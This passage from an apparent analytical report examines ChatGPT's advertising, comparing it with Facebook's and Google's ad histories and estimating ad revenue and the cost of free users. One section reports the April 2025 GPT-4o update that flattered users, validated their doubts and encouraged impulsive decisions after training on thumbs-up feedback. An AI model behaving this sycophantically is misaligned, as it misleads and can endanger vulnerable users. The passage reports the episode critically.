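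OpenAI doesn't face those problems, because it can randomly vary how the ad system uses past chats without telling users. It can also see the ads that lost each auction, the system's predictions and the signals behind them. It must also have large records of how people respond to the ads ChatGPT shows in boxes, since it bills many advertisers by the click. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) points out that no such records exist for ads embedded in chatbot answers.

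With those records, OpenAI could study the small groups that outside experiments miss. It could identify people who had recently written about debt, grief or panic, and stop the ad system from using those chats for a randomly chosen half of the group. If the other half clicked and bought more, the system would be profiting from what they had confided. OpenAI would then need to find out whether they regretted their purchases, probably by asking advertisers for records of refunds and complaints.

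## Does advertising push companies to break their own promises?

Hitzig expects ad income to weaken the rules OpenAI wrote for its own ads, as she says happened at Facebook. The record partly supports her, but it links some of Facebook's broken promises to advertising much more closely than others.

### Facebook's votes

In February 2009 Facebook gave itself the right to use anything people had uploaded, for any purpose, even after they left the site, according to *Consumer Cases*, a page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Two months later it let users choose between its old policies and a new set, in a vote that would bind the company if 30 per cent of users took part. Only 0.32 per cent did, as the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported, but Facebook accepted the result anyway. It also said it would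 lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, which quotes researchers who had called the exercise "democracy theatre".

Facebook held two more votes in 2012, and the threshold was still 30 per cent. The table combines the 2009 reports with Facebook's own results for the June 2012 vote and the December count from ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012).

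| Vote | Votes cast | In favour of the new documents | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | About 75% | 60 million | Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 13% | Over 270 million | Facebook adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 12% | About 300 million | Facebook adopted them and ended voting |

Before the June ballot, Facebook's communications chief, Schrage, prepared users for the end of voting. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, he pointed out that the company had grown from 200 million to more than 900 million users and had just gone public. He argued that regulators now provided a new layer of accountability. In November he proposed dropping the votes because a 30 per cent turnout was unattainable and the system encouraged large numbers of poor comments, DW reported. Under the rules, 7,000 comments triggered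 a ballot.

Facebook followed its published rule each time, so the only promise it plainly broke was its promise to lower the threshold, but a voting right that takes 300 million people to exercise is of little use. The link to advertising is weaker. The December proposals also allowed Facebook to use data from Instagram, which it had just bought, for ads, and the stock-market listing must have increased the pressure for revenue. But Schrage's complaint about turnout was true, and a social network without ads might have wanted to end the votes too.

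### Facebook's privacy promises

The fullest official account of Facebook's early conduct is *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2012), a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. In December 2009 Facebook made some of its users' information public, including their friend lists and the pages they followed, even if they had earlier chosen to hide it. Before the change, about 586,000 people had blocked the apps their friends used from seeing any of their information. Facebook said the change would give people "more control".

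The FTC called this deceptive, and also unfair because Facebook had applied the new terms to information it already held. Hitzig makes a similar moral complaint about ChatGPT's archive.

According to the FTC, Facebook also broke its promises about advertisers. In April 2010, a company blog post denied that Facebook gave advertisers names or other information about people who clicked on ads, and added, "Any assertion to the contrary is false. Period". The FTC alleged that from September 2008 until 26 May 2010, Facebook's site often passed an advertiser the user ID of anyone who clicked on its ad. If the ad had targeted 23-year-old men who were interested in men and liked a certain prescription drug, the advertiser could use the ID to find a user's real name and connect it to all of those facts.

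Six weeks after that practice stopped, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote, "We never sell your personal information to anyone". OpenAI's promise in January 2026, quoted by Gizmodo, was "we never sell your data to advertisers". The similar wording is not evidence of whether OpenAI is honest. But Facebook's case is a warning, because without selling any data, the company could still reveal who users were when they clicked an ad. The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT is the campaign label that an ad's link can include.

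Facebook agreed to settle in November 2011, and the FTC (2012) made the settlement final the following August. The settlement required Facebook to get people's express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC noted that its complaint was not a finding that Facebook had broken the law, and that Facebook did not admit to doing so by settling.

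The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that four months after the 2012 order took effect, Facebook removed a warning that friends' apps could see what people shared, even though it was still sharing that information. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but it privately let dozens of developers continue, some until June 2018. It also asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then used the numbers for advertising without properly telling them.

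Facebook paid $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty ever imposed, and accepted a new privacy committee on its board. The FTC (2019) approved the deal by three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) called the violations "a direct result" of advertising based on people's behaviour.

Chopra's best evidence is internal documents about app developers that took more data than they should have. Facebook let them keep their access if they spent above a certain amount on ads, and cut off those that spent less. That and the phone numbers are direct evidence that Facebook bent its rules for advertising income. The 2009 changes and the sharing of friends' data are less clear evidence. They helped Facebook attract developers and get people to share more, which would have tempted any fast-growing social network, however it made money. Chopra attributes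 the whole record to the ad model, which is more than the documents show.

### Google's search ads

Google is a useful second case because its ads, like ChatGPT's, appear beside answers to questions. Google never promised to keep a particular ad label, so its history shows a weakening standard more than a broken promise.

For years Google set its top ads apart with a shaded background. It changed the shade from blue to yellow in 2007, and Google (2007) announced at the same time that only a click on an ad's top line would count, where previously a click anywhere in the box had. That probably cost it some accidental clicks. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* traces what came next:

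- 2013: a paler yellow, then no shading at all, with a small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad
- 2016: a green label that matched the colour of the web addresses on the page
- May 2019: on phones, a plain black label in the place where ordinary results had a site's icon
- January 2020: the same design on computers, which Google began to revise almost at once after a backlash

In 2013, the FTC advised search engines to use prominent shading, a clear border or both to distinguish ads. Edelman quotes this advice in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* and compares it with Google's labels. Google dropped its shading within months of the FTC's advice. The company maintained that its changes did no harm. In its tests of the green label that replaced the yellow one, people could tell ads from other results as well as before, according to MarTech's *Green is in, yellow is out in Google text ad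 labels*.

The labels have since become more prominent. Google moved to a bold "Sponsored" on its own line, as Search Engine Land reported in *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*, and then to a larger heading that stays visible as people scroll, with a button to hide the ads. So even if advertising income pushes a company to make its labels less visible, a public backlash or a regulator's attention can lead it to make them more visible again.

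There is much less evidence on ad load, the number of ads people see. The Decoder gave no figures for its claim that Google's search ads had grown more intrusive. Google says people will never see more than four text ads in one group. A page can have one group at the top and another at the bottom, plus shopping ads, so that limit doesn't cap the total.

Internal emails from the US government's antitrust case against Google are more revealing than the labels. In February 2019, the company's advertising managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling behind forecast. In *Search revenue code yellow*, Fisher and Dischler (2019) told the heads of search and of Google's browser, Chrome. Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, asked recipients to keep the news within a small group because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

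Google had a firewall between its search and advertising teams, but during an emergency in 2019 it reassigned search and Chrome engineers to find out why people were searching less, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money". He noted in a draft that Google could easily get people to search more by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. He testified that his team would never have done this. He and the head of advertising agreed to replace the measure that had caused the trouble.

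By May the revenue problem had returned. In *Important SQV Update*, an email thread about search volume, Dischler (2019) pressed the Chrome team to undo a change to the browser's address bar that had reduced searches. Anil Sabharwal, who led the team, replied that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. Dischler also mentioned that a new mobile layout due that month would be "very revenue positive". He didn't describe the layout, but it was probably the redesign with the black ad labels, which Google launched in May.

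Google's spokesman said at the time of the trial that ads do not affect the ordinary search results, and none of these emails contradicts him. After two decades of search advertising, Google still wasn't selling places in those results. That is encouraging for OpenAI's promise of answer independence, because a clear rule against selling answers is easy to state and embarrassing to break. Google gave way on matters that had no clear rule, such as the shade of a label or how much a product team should care about the quarter's revenue.

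### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists would call this a commitment problem. A company gains by making a promise today and will gain by breaking it later, and nothing binds it in between. The promise can be entirely sincere. A simple model of the choice is that a company loosens a rule when:

g × A > d × (A + S) + q × F

Here A is yearly advertising income, and loosening the rule would raise it by a proportion g. S is all other income, and d is the share of total income the company would lose as people left. F is the possible penalty, and q is the chance of having to pay it.

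Suppose, with invented figures, that the company earns $20 billion a year from subscriptions and other sources besides ads. Loosening its promised rule on the use of past chats would raise ad income by 10 per cent but drive away customers worth 1 per cent of all income, and no penalty is likely. If ads bring in $1 billion a year, loosening the rule gains $100 million and loses $210 million, so the company keeps its promise. If ads bring in $10 billion, loosening the rule gains $1 billion and loses $300 million, so keeping the promise costs the company $700 million a year, even though nobody there has become less honest.

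With no penalty, the tipping point comes when the share of income from ads exceeds d divided by g, or 10 per cent in this example. Simo expects ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue, but that minority could still exceed 10 per cent. If ads made up 40 per cent of income, the company would keep the promise only if breaking it cost more than 4 per cent of its total income.

It is also easier to measure g than the loss of trust. A company can learn g in two weeks by showing a new kind of ad to some users and not others. Users lose trust over years, for many reasons at once, so a manager who wants to defend the rule has no comparable number. Sabharwal had this difficulty when he argued that small annoyances would eventually drive people away from Chrome. His colleagues had a revenue estimate, and he asked of his own side of the argument, "how do I show it's ever worth it".

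Small steps make the loss even harder to notice. Google took twelve years and several intermediate designs to go from marking ads with a shaded box to marking them with a black label. People might have objected if it had made the whole change at once in 2007. The loudest protest came when the last step reached computer screens.

The model doesn't account for people who keep a promise simply because they made it. Such people matter, and the Google emails include several who resisted. But they had to win the argument each quarter, because the advertising team could raise it again whenever revenue fell short.

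### How far OpenAI resembles Facebook

The most important difference between Facebook and OpenAI is where their income comes from. The Justice Department put Facebook's 2018 revenue at $55.8 billion, almost all of it from advertising, so Facebook had little other income to lose, and S in the model was close to zero. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and services to businesses, and those customers could leave over a privacy scandal even though they never see an ad.

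ChatGPT's users can also leave more easily. Someone who quit Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, but someone who quits ChatGPT can start using Claude or Google's Gemini right away. They would give up their chat history and whatever ChatGPT remembers about them, a real loss for heavy users, but one that doesn't depend on what their friends do. In an antitrust complaint, the California Attorney General and other states alleged that Facebook had held monopoly power for almost a decade. Their suit failed, but a company whose users feel stuck would have less reason to worry about losing them.

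Competition lets users leave a company that breaks its promises, but it also makes the company more desperate for money and users. If rivals loosen their own rules, users may have no better alternative.

Facebook's worst breaches involved outsiders, mostly app developers who received data directly. OpenAI's design keeps chats away from advertisers, so that kind of failure is less likely. If OpenAI drifts from its promises, the change is more likely to be in how its own systems use the chats, which is harder for outsiders to detect.

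Penalties should deter OpenAI more than they deterred Facebook in 2009, since the FTC has now shown that it will punish a company for breaking privacy promises, but it is doubtful how much more. The $5 billion fine was about a month of Facebook's revenue, and it came after the conduct had gone on for years. A company that expected a one-in-ten chance of such a fine would have counted it as a $500 million cost. Chopra believed that Facebook had gained more than it paid. The FTC answered that a court would probably not have imposed a larger fine. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that Facebook could obey the new order and still change its privacy policies whenever it liked.

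Two other differences count against OpenAI. It needs money badly, as Olson pointed out, and it has left itself free to change its advertising. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compared the modest launch to the early ads of Google and Facebook, and quoted OpenAI's plan to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models". Adding these wouldn't break OpenAI's word, but people may still feel misled, as Facebook's users could when the company applied the 30 per cent rule after telling them it would lower the threshold.

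On balance, the comparison with Facebook is a good argument that OpenAI's promises need more than good intentions behind them, but it doesn't help much in predicting when, or whether, OpenAI will break them. Google's record suggests looking first at promises that are matters of degree, such as how clearly ads are labeled or which "select signals" the system takes from past chats.

### Did the drift begin before the ads?

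Hitzig also suggested that OpenAI had begun to pursue engagement before it sold any ads. The best-documented episode is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model praised bad ideas extravagantly. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

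OpenAI trains its models by having them write several responses to a prompt, scoring the responses with a set of "reward signals", and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

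Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was adjusting the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user data looked good.

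For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people who tried the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, a detail that OpenAI's account had left vague. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but was overruled.

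The rollback didn't fully solve the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored was one of the recent updates that Altman acknowledged were too sycophantic. That version remained the default for months. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that flattery caused the crises, but they are why the problem was serious.

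OpenAI has promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but a team could keep that promise while working hard to turn weekly users into daily ones. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. The company's advertising principles of January 2026 again rule out optimising for time spent.

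In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model that outside experts judged safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that people would be able to give ChatGPT a friendlier personality.

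This is good evidence that OpenAI was under pressure to increase engagement. Hitzig was right that it was pursuing daily use before the ads, and in April 2025 it let favourable user data outweigh its own testers' concerns about flattery. There is no comparable evidence that advertising caused this pressure. ChatGPT carried no ads until ten months after the April update, and Turley blamed competition in his message. Leaked forecasts show that OpenAI already hoped to earn money from free users, so some managers may have been thinking of future advertisers, but no public document connects those hopes to the design of GPT-4o. When OpenAI had to choose in December, it delayed the ads to work on ChatGPT.

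Pressure from investors and rivals and the hope of selling subscriptions seem enough to explain what happened. OpenAI wrote in August that people who found ChatGPT helpful would "decide to subscribe for the long haul". When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, four days after the ad test began, some users who had grown attached to the model protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI went ahead, so users' attachment doesn't always determine what the company does, though by its own figures only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day.

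Ads do give OpenAI a new reason to want users to return, but only on the Free and Go tiers. Before February 2026, a free user who came back every evening to chat used OpenAI's computing power but brought in no revenue unless she eventually subscribed. Now OpenAI can show her ads on each visit. The case for blaming advertising would be much stronger if OpenAI began choosing models for the Free and Go tiers by how often people return, while choosing models for Plus subscribers on other grounds.

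## Does ChatGPT need advertising to stay free?

OpenAI also defends ads by pointing to its free users, who cost money to serve and bring in none. The company says advertising lets people who can't afford a subscription use good AI. That could be true even if Hitzig is right about the incentives ads create.

### OpenAI's case

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). About 1.1 billion users, or roughly eleven in twelve, don't pay.

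OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving free users, but it can be roughly estimated. OpenAI spent more than $9 billion on computing in 2025, according to an estimate in *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If all $9 billion had gone to serving ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, each would have cost about $11 a year. A free user probably costs much less, because a lot of the computing is used to train new models and serve paying customers. But even at $5 each, an invented but plausible figure, 1.1 billion people would cost $5.5 billion a year.

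ChatGPT was free without ads for more than three years, until February 2026, while investors covered the cost of running it. A free chatbot therefore doesn't need advertising as long as somebody is willing to lose money on it.

That willingness may be running out. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Still, a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that pace, so free users are in no immediate danger of losing the product.

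OpenAI can argue more convincingly that ads make free ChatGPT better than that free ChatGPT couldn't exist without them. In January it said ads would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Free users can already avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, so in effect the ads pay for those extra messages and tools. The extra messages matter to a student who runs out the night before an exam and can't spare $20 a month for Plus.

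In a post on 4 February, Altman wrote that "access creates agency" and that OpenAI needed to "bring AI to billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprinted the post in full.

Advertisers usually pay most to reach people with money to spend, so the people Altman was describing will tend to bring in the least advertising income, and ads shown to richer users will have to support them. OpenAI can choose to spend the money that way, but it publishes no accounts that would show whether it does. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the ads as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock-market listing. OpenAI could want both to diversify its revenue and to support poorer users.

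### What the 83 per cent survey can show

The most quoted evidence that users will accept ads in exchange for free access comes from Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The research firm polled 409 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada from 6 to 9 February, and 83 per cent said they would keep using free tiers despite ads. Gizmodo reported this as a finding about ChatGPT, but Forrester had asked about "answer engines" in general. The respondents belonged to Forrester's own online community, and the firm did not weight the results to match any country's population.

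A survey like this can show that most users don't expect ads to drive them away. That helps OpenAI, since ads would defeat their purpose if they drove most free users away. But users may tolerate ads whether or not OpenAI needs the revenue, so their tolerance doesn't show that the ads were necessary.

It is also weak evidence about how people would view the ads that worry Hitzig. Almost everyone answered before ChatGPT had shown an ad, and may have been imagining a banner under a recipe. The same respondents didn't want companies using their personal data without permission. It is consistent to accept a contextual ad but object to one that draws on months of private chats.

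A YouGov poll of recent users of AI tools in Britain was more informative because it let them attach a condition. Only 21 per cent were unconditionally open to ads in return for free use, while 45 per cent said it would depend on how intrusive the ads were. Another 21 per cent preferred a paid or limited version. So about two-thirds were open to ads in some form, but most of them could change their minds if the ads became more intrusive.

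People's behavior is better evidence than their predictions. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users dismissed few ads. This is consistent with Forrester's result, though OpenAI chose the measures and gave no figures.

### Anthropic's promise and its commercials

Anthropic took the opposite position that February, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot would stay free of ads. The post gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while one that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

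Anthropic objected even to ads kept separate from a chatbot's answers, because they would give a company a reason to get people to use the chatbot longer and more often, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic acknowledged that transparent or opt-in ads could avoid some of these problems, but argued that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

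Anthropic's commercials were blunter. The company released four and ran two during the Super Bowl, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The four ads opened with the words "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" and "Treachery". In each, someone asks an actor playing a chatbot for personal advice and gets a sales pitch. One young man who wants six-pack abs is offered a discount code for shoe insoles.

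Altman called Anthropic's campaign "clearly dishonest", and he was right on one narrow point. The commercials showed pitches in the middle of the advice, which OpenAI had promised not to allow. They never named ChatGPT, but OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier, so viewers who followed the news could guess the target. Anthropic's written argument against separate, labelled ads represented OpenAI's plan much more fairly.

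Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". That was unfair too, since Anthropic has a free plan, and Altman conceded in the next sentence that OpenAI also sells to rich people. He made a stronger point about scale, saying that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, so OpenAI had "a differently-shaped problem".

Anthropic's promise is also easier to keep because it has far fewer free users than OpenAI and would gain less from ads. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The promise also helps it sell Claude. Galloway, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), called it a classic brand strategy that OpenAI could not easily answer because it was already committed to ads.

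This means that Claude's example can't show that a company with a billion free users could also go without ads. It doesn't make Anthropic's reasoning wrong, just as OpenAI's need for money doesn't make Altman's wrong.

Anthropic's promise also allows for change. The post says that if the company needs to revisit its approach, it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so". Forrester expects Anthropic to change course eventually, as Altman did. OpenAI's promise always to offer some way to avoid ads is much narrower, but it has no such clause.

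### What other chatbot makers do

Other companies put ads in chatbots before OpenAI did. Microsoft has supported them in Copilot since September 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat. Perplexity, an AI search company, started selling ads in November 2024, but by February 2026 Forrester thought the business was "on ice". Google began testing ads in May 2025 in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine. According to PPC Land (2026), Microsoft and Google were already earning billions from AI-powered ad placements when OpenAI announced its test.

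Google was more cautious about ads in Gemini, its separate chatbot. Digiday's *As ChatGPT’s growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* suggested that people who left ChatGPT for Gemini might eventually see ads there too.

Google and Microsoft offer little guidance on whether OpenAI needs advertising, because Google can pay for a free chatbot with its search ads and Microsoft with its software business. OpenAI has more free users than any other independent AI company and no older business to support them. But its sales to companies are growing, and Hitzig's proposed cross-subsidy would start with those sales.

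### What the ads earn

At the end of August, OpenAI announced that its ads had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, with more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT each week. That is at most about $1 a year per weekly user. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports newer figures that Friar gave in early December. The table compares these with OpenAI's total annualised revenue, which Forlini puts at roughly $50 billion at the end of November.

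| Date | Annualised ad revenue | Per weekly user a year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2026 | $1 billion | At most $1.00 | 2% |
| Before the November holidays | $2 billion | About $1.70 | 4% |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $2.50 | 6% |

The last two rows assume 1.2 billion weekly users. All the averages include people who never see ads, such as Plus subscribers, so the average income per person who sees ads is higher.

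The $3 billion figure should be treated with caution because a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even one day, and Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its total. If the figure reflects only the holiday peak, the run rate in January could be much lower.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* put OpenAI's ad revenue target for the year at $2.5 billion. The latest run rate is above that, but actual revenue so far is probably far below it. If the run rate rose steadily from zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion in late November, then stayed at $3 billion through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026, a little over a third of the target. That is close to the $1 billion OpenAI had forecast from free users in the documents that leaked in 2025.

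New subscriptions could replace the ad revenue at its present level. A Go subscriber in the United States pays $96 a year. At that price, about 10 million new subscribers, or 1 per cent of the people who now pay nothing, would match the August run rate, and about 31 million would match the latest one. The real numbers would be higher because Go costs much less in countries such as India.

OpenAI's target for ad revenue in 2030 is $100 billion, about 1.8 times Facebook's entire revenue in 2018 ($55.8 billion). To reach it from $3 billion at the end of 2026, ad revenue would have to grow about 2.4 times every year for four years. With today's 1.2 billion users, ads would have to bring in an average of about $83 per user a year, or $7 a month, which is nearly the American price of ChatGPT Go. With 2 billion users, the average would still be $50 a year.

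One sign of rapid growth is that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that some advertising agencies were complaining about poor results just before the August announcement. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thought OpenAI was hoping to repeat Google's rise but did not think the two cases were the same. The 2030 target looks very ambitious, and nearly a year of growth from zero is weak evidence about the next four years.

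### If free users become cheaper to serve

Whether ChatGPT needs advertising to stay free depends as much on OpenAI's costs as on its income. In the post that Tom's Guide reprinted, Altman said OpenAI would work to offer more intelligence "for lower and lower prices", which would be easier if its own costs fell.

The earlier guess was that each free user costs OpenAI $5 a year. If the cost of an ordinary chat fell by 90 per cent in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same service would cost 50 cents a year per user. The total for 1.1 billion people would drop from $5.5 billion to $550 million, about 1 per cent of OpenAI's present revenue. OpenAI could then keep that version of ChatGPT free without ads.

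But users want the service to improve. OpenAI could spend the savings on newer models, longer answers or agents that work on a task for an hour, and its total bill might not fall at all. So whether ChatGPT needs advertising depends on what people expect to get free. If costs fell that fast, a chatbot as good as last year's wouldn't need advertising, but free access to something near the best available model might.

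### If ads stay small, or if they hit the target

If ads end up bringing in around 2 to 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, the company will struggle to argue that free access depends on them. Even $3 billion a year in ad revenue would be only about a fifteenth of the cash it expects to burn in 2026. Giving up the ads would hurt OpenAI but would not determine whether it survives.

OpenAI also has less to gain from breaking its promises if its ad business is small. However, missing a revenue target can create pressure whatever the size of the business, as Google's "code yellow" over a missed forecast showed. An ad team that expected $2.5 billion and earned less than half of that could face similar pressure, especially before a stock-market listing.

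If OpenAI reaches $100 billion a year in ad income, ads could pay for excellent free access, covering that $5.5 billion bill 18 times over. OpenAI could spend the rest on much better models for free users, or on data centres, research and shareholders, but the access argument would justify only the part spent on free users. Keeping the rules would also become far more expensive. If loosening one of them raised ad income by 10 per cent, keeping it would cost OpenAI $300 million a year at the latest run rate and $10 billion a year at the 2030 target.

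Simo expects that ads will "probably forever" remain a minority of revenue. For that to hold if ads brought in $100 billion, OpenAI would need total revenue of more than $200 billion, over four times its present run rate.

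## Has OpenAI kept its advertising promises since February 2026?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had been showing ads in ChatGPT for almost ten months, and a small American test had become a business with an annualised run rate in the billions of dollars. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, so those ten months are a fairly short first test of her prediction.

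OpenAI can expand its advertising without changing its rules, relax a rule by publishing a weaker one, or break a rule that is still in force. Published documents show the first two fairly clearly, but they don't reliably show breaches because a company has little reason to disclose them.

OpenAI made only some of its promises permanent. In its February post, OpenAI said it would "always remain true" that answers are independent, conversations are private and users have meaningful control. But it promised to keep ads away from under-18s and from topics such as health, mental health and politics only "during our test", and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. OpenAI could therefore loosen those rules later without breaking a promise, although many people who read them in February probably assumed they were permanent.

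### How far the ads have spread

- 16 and 17 April: ads went live in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Keyword.
- About 23 April: OpenAI began showing ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, as PPC Land (2026) reported.
- 5 May: OpenAI began opening a self-service Ads Manager to American businesses and let advertisers pay by the click as well as by the view.
- June: ads reached the United Kingdom on the 6th, and Japan and South Korea on the 22nd, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*.
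- Late August: OpenAI expanded to 31 European countries, which it had announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), and to India.
- 16 September: OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents.
- 23 September: OpenAI added seven Asian markets, as it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*.
- 5 October: OpenAI introduced visual ads and wider measurement in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).
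- 21 October: OpenAI added 26 countries and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.
- November: The Information reported deals with the ad-technology firms Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT.

OpenAI reported a total of 89 countries in October, while The Information reported 83. OpenAI's figure is probably right, because The Information and Rijo both reported 63 for September, and 26 more makes 89.

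Most of this growth is consistent with the promises. None of the January principles limited the number of countries or advertisers, and OpenAI said in February that new formats and ways of buying would follow. Charging by the click rather than by the view may make one promise slightly easier to keep, because showing more ads in a longer conversation earns OpenAI nothing extra unless someone clicks. More chats still give people more chances to click, though. By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for later outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI.

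OpenAI's September list of ad-free plans could mislead readers. Rijo noticed that it named only Plus, Pro and Enterprise, dropping Business and Education, but nothing suggested that those two plans had started to carry ads. OpenAI's current guide for advertisers still excludes "any Business plan".

### The promises then and now

The table compares OpenAI's wording at launch with its later policies and announcements. The most important of these is *Ad policies* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 20 November.

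| Promise | January or February 2026 | By late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer independence | Ads do not influence answers | Same promise | None in the wording |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers do not see chats, and OpenAI never sells them user data | Same promise, but advertisers can send OpenAI purchase data and customer lists | Expansion around the promise |
| Clear labels | Labelled and separate from answers, at first below them | Same promise, but some ads appear while ChatGPT makes an image | Expansion |
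| No ads for under-18s | Logged-in adults only | Same exclusion for accounts, but ads also reach logged-out users | Relaxation |
| No ads near health or mental health | Covers both topics | Covers sensitive personal conditions and significant distress | Relaxation |
| No ads near politics | Covers the topic | Covers advocacy, campaigning and contentious social issues | Relaxation |
| User control | Users can turn off personalisation, clear ad data and avoid ads | OpenAI still offers control over personalisation and ad-free plans | No clear change |
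| No optimising for time spent | Stated in January | Not withdrawn, but missing from the February restatement | Unclear |

The new visual ads appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to finish an image, instead of in the original position below the answer. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) calls this wait the processing time between prompts. In January, OpenAI had described the bottom of the answer only as a starting place, so this is an expansion. It had promised that ads would always be labelled and separate. However, the new ads are probably harder to ignore, because a person waiting for a picture has little else to look at.

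It was less clear in February whether the promise about time spent still applied. OpenAI's post that month kept the January heading "Long-term value" but replaced the commitments on time spent and on putting trust above revenue with a description of how ads could help people discover products. OpenAI introduced the post as putting the January principles into practice, so the omission didn't withdraw them. In June its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, still contrasted OpenAI with the "attention economy" and said consumers wanted usefulness, AdExchanger reported.

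### Health, politics and "personal vulnerability"

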